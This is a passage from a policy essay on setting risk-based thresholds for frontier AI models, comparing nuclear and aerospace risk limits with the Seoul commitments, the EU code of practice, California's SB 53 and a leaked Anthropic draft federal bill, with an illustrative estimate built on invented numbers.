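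They therefore suggest that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. It should then map how a model could cause harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit. The company tests its models against the threshold, and also considers risk estimates when deciding whether to release them.

Setting a limit on the risk itself would make capability thresholds less arbitrary. Companies currently write separate thresholds for biology, hacking and other dangers, and nothing ensures that they correspond to similar levels of risk. A common unit, such as expected deaths a year, would show whether a company was spending heavily on one danger and neglecting a larger one. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable.

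Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk is hard to estimate. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in infrastructure. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that none of them can skew the overall estimate.

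A limit's scope matters as much as its value. American regulators once set separate risk limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, at 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. An AI company could exploit separate limits by dividing one danger into many scenarios, each within its limit.

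Companies must also decide which risks to attribute to their own models. If each company counts only the risk that its model adds to the risk from its competitors' models, each may release a dangerous model because the others are about to.

Other industries offer no obvious risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. Much of this variation reflects political choices about how to weigh deaths against benefits, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to set the limit.

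### The Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments let companies define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people would use the model. The leading developers mostly chose capabilities, and no government set a maximum probability of disaster.

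The EU's more detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to set measurable tiers as acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. Companies normally define these tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and the company must explain why it considers the risk in each tier acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards before going ahead, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

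This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk. The NRC chose the 0.1% itself, and reactor owners had to accept it.

### An estimate with invented numbers

The following example estimates how often a model might cause a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. All the inputs are invented. Each has a middle value and a range from one third of that value to three times that value.

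| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously attempt an attack each year | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Increase in the chance of success from using the model | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that a successful attack kills more than 50 people | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| **Attacks a year due to the model** | **3.7 × 10^-6** | **3 × 10^-4** | **2.4 × 10^-2** |

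The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. The middle estimate is one attack in about 3,300 years, the high estimate is one in 41 years, and the low estimate is one in 270,000 years. Each input is uncertain only by a factor of three either way, but the highest result is more than 6,000 times the lowest.

All four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of about

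3^√4 = 9

either way, which gives a range from 3.3 × 10^-5 to 2.7 × 10^-3. This is still an 81-fold range. It would be wider if one mistake, such as underestimating the model, affected several inputs.

Suppose a regulator allows at most one such attack in 10,000 years, or 10^-4 a year. The middle estimate is three times this limit, but there is about a 20% chance that the true risk is below it. A company that wanted to pass could halve each input, which would be hard to dispute. Its estimate would then fall by a factor of 16 to 1.9 × 10^-5, below the limit.

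The regulator can also use the estimate to derive a capability threshold. With the other inputs at their middle values, the risk reaches 10^-4 when the model raises a group's chance of success by

10^-4 / (3 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33%

or a third of a percentage point. If better safeguards stopped 99% of groups instead of 90%, the model could add ten times as much before passing the limit.

No practical experiment could detect such a small effect directly. If about 6% of people succeeded at a task without the model, a trial would need around 80,000 participants in each group to detect an increase of a third of a percentage point. The laboratory trial of 2025 had about 77 per group. Testers would still have to use indirect evidence, such as scores on written plans. But the calculation shows which inputs matter and how much the risk would fall with better safeguards, even when the total risk is very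 uncertain.

### Fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage

California's SB 53 uses training compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, but it defines catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm. Such a risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

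SB 53 specifies a size of harm but no probability. An early nuclear proposal specified both. In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee suggested that a reactor accident as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million years of operation. SB 53 uses a roughly similar number of deaths, but its word for how likely the harm must be, "material", could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

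This vagueness does little damage in SB 53, because the figure mostly determines which dangers a company must think about and write down. Assessing a risk that turns out to be negligible takes fairly little effort. Having to withdraw a model is a far greater burden, so a law that uses the same figure to order withdrawals needs to be clearer about probability.

The two thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, are reasonably consistent. Together they imply a value of $20 million per death, while American agencies usually value a prevented death at around $13 million. Harm at either threshold would fall far short of the end of civilisation. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, ten times the threshold, though a court might not count all of that as damage to property.

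The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over separate incidents. A model that helped criminals steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies, in unconnected attacks, would cause $2 billion in losses without reaching the threshold. The restriction is sensible for a law about catastrophes, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of a model's total harm.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

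In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the wording resembles SB 53's.

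California's SB 53 requires a company to do more analysis when a risk is this large. The draft uses the same figure as the minimum for government action, so the government could not act on smaller risks.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's procedure for checking and blocking models. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

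Anthropic said the draft put the Advanced AI Framework, which it had promoted since June, into legal form. It called the proposals "sensible policies". In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for legislative text. Amodei has cited biological attacks, job losses and loss of human control as reasons for federal action, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

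Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft bill, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode was "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

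Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei later said that the team had gone further than intended by writing a complete document, that its language on state laws was too broad, and that Amodei had not read it. But Amodei also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. The company's concessions therefore concerned the override of state law more than the high bar for blocking a model.

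The critics' objection to that bar is strong, mainly because of the word "imminent". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next few years. The expected harm is 100 deaths, twice the bill's figure. But a court could easily find that such an unlikely attack, perhaps years away, is not imminent. The government might then have to wait until somebody was preparing an attack, and by then copies of an open model would be widespread.

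The bill also makes the government prove its case, although the company has most of the evidence. Under nuclear law, by contrast, the owner must show that a reactor is safe before running it. Applying that rule to every AI model would be excessive, because most are harmless, but it is more reasonable for the few that independent evaluators have already found dangerous.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

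Anthropic had recently experienced the opposite approach. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, though it had published no threshold for such a decision. It allowed the models back on July 1. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary system of early government access to leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

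Discretion has advantages in an emergency. The department could act without first proving a number of deaths that nobody can calculate with confidence, and it could respond to a danger that legislators had not foreseen. Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, although SB 53 covers both. A court restricted to the draft's list could not block a model that helped people make nerve gas unless the danger also involved one of the listed causes.

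But a company cannot prepare for a threshold that does not exist, so Anthropic could not have tested its models against the government's standard before releasing them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally, or whether they are responding to danger, politics or an unrelated dispute with a company. If the threshold were a published figure, companies could contest it and judges could apply it.

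A threshold for severity alone provides less of this protection than it seems to, because most of the dispute will be about probability. A court could accept that an attack would kill more than 50 people and still have no guidance on whether a 1% chance of it was enough. Congress could ask courts to weigh the probability of harm against its size, so that the more people a model could kill, the smaller the chance needed to justify blocking it. The estimates would be as rough as those in the invented example, but judges already decide cases on uncertain expert evidence.

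Congress could also make the standard depend on how long a model stays off the market. An agency might suspend a model for up to 30 days if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a severe risk and published those grounds, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It would have to convince a court to extend the suspension. The withdrawal in June lasted 19 days, so it would not have needed a court's approval, but the Commerce Department would have had to publish its grounds for suspecting a severe risk.
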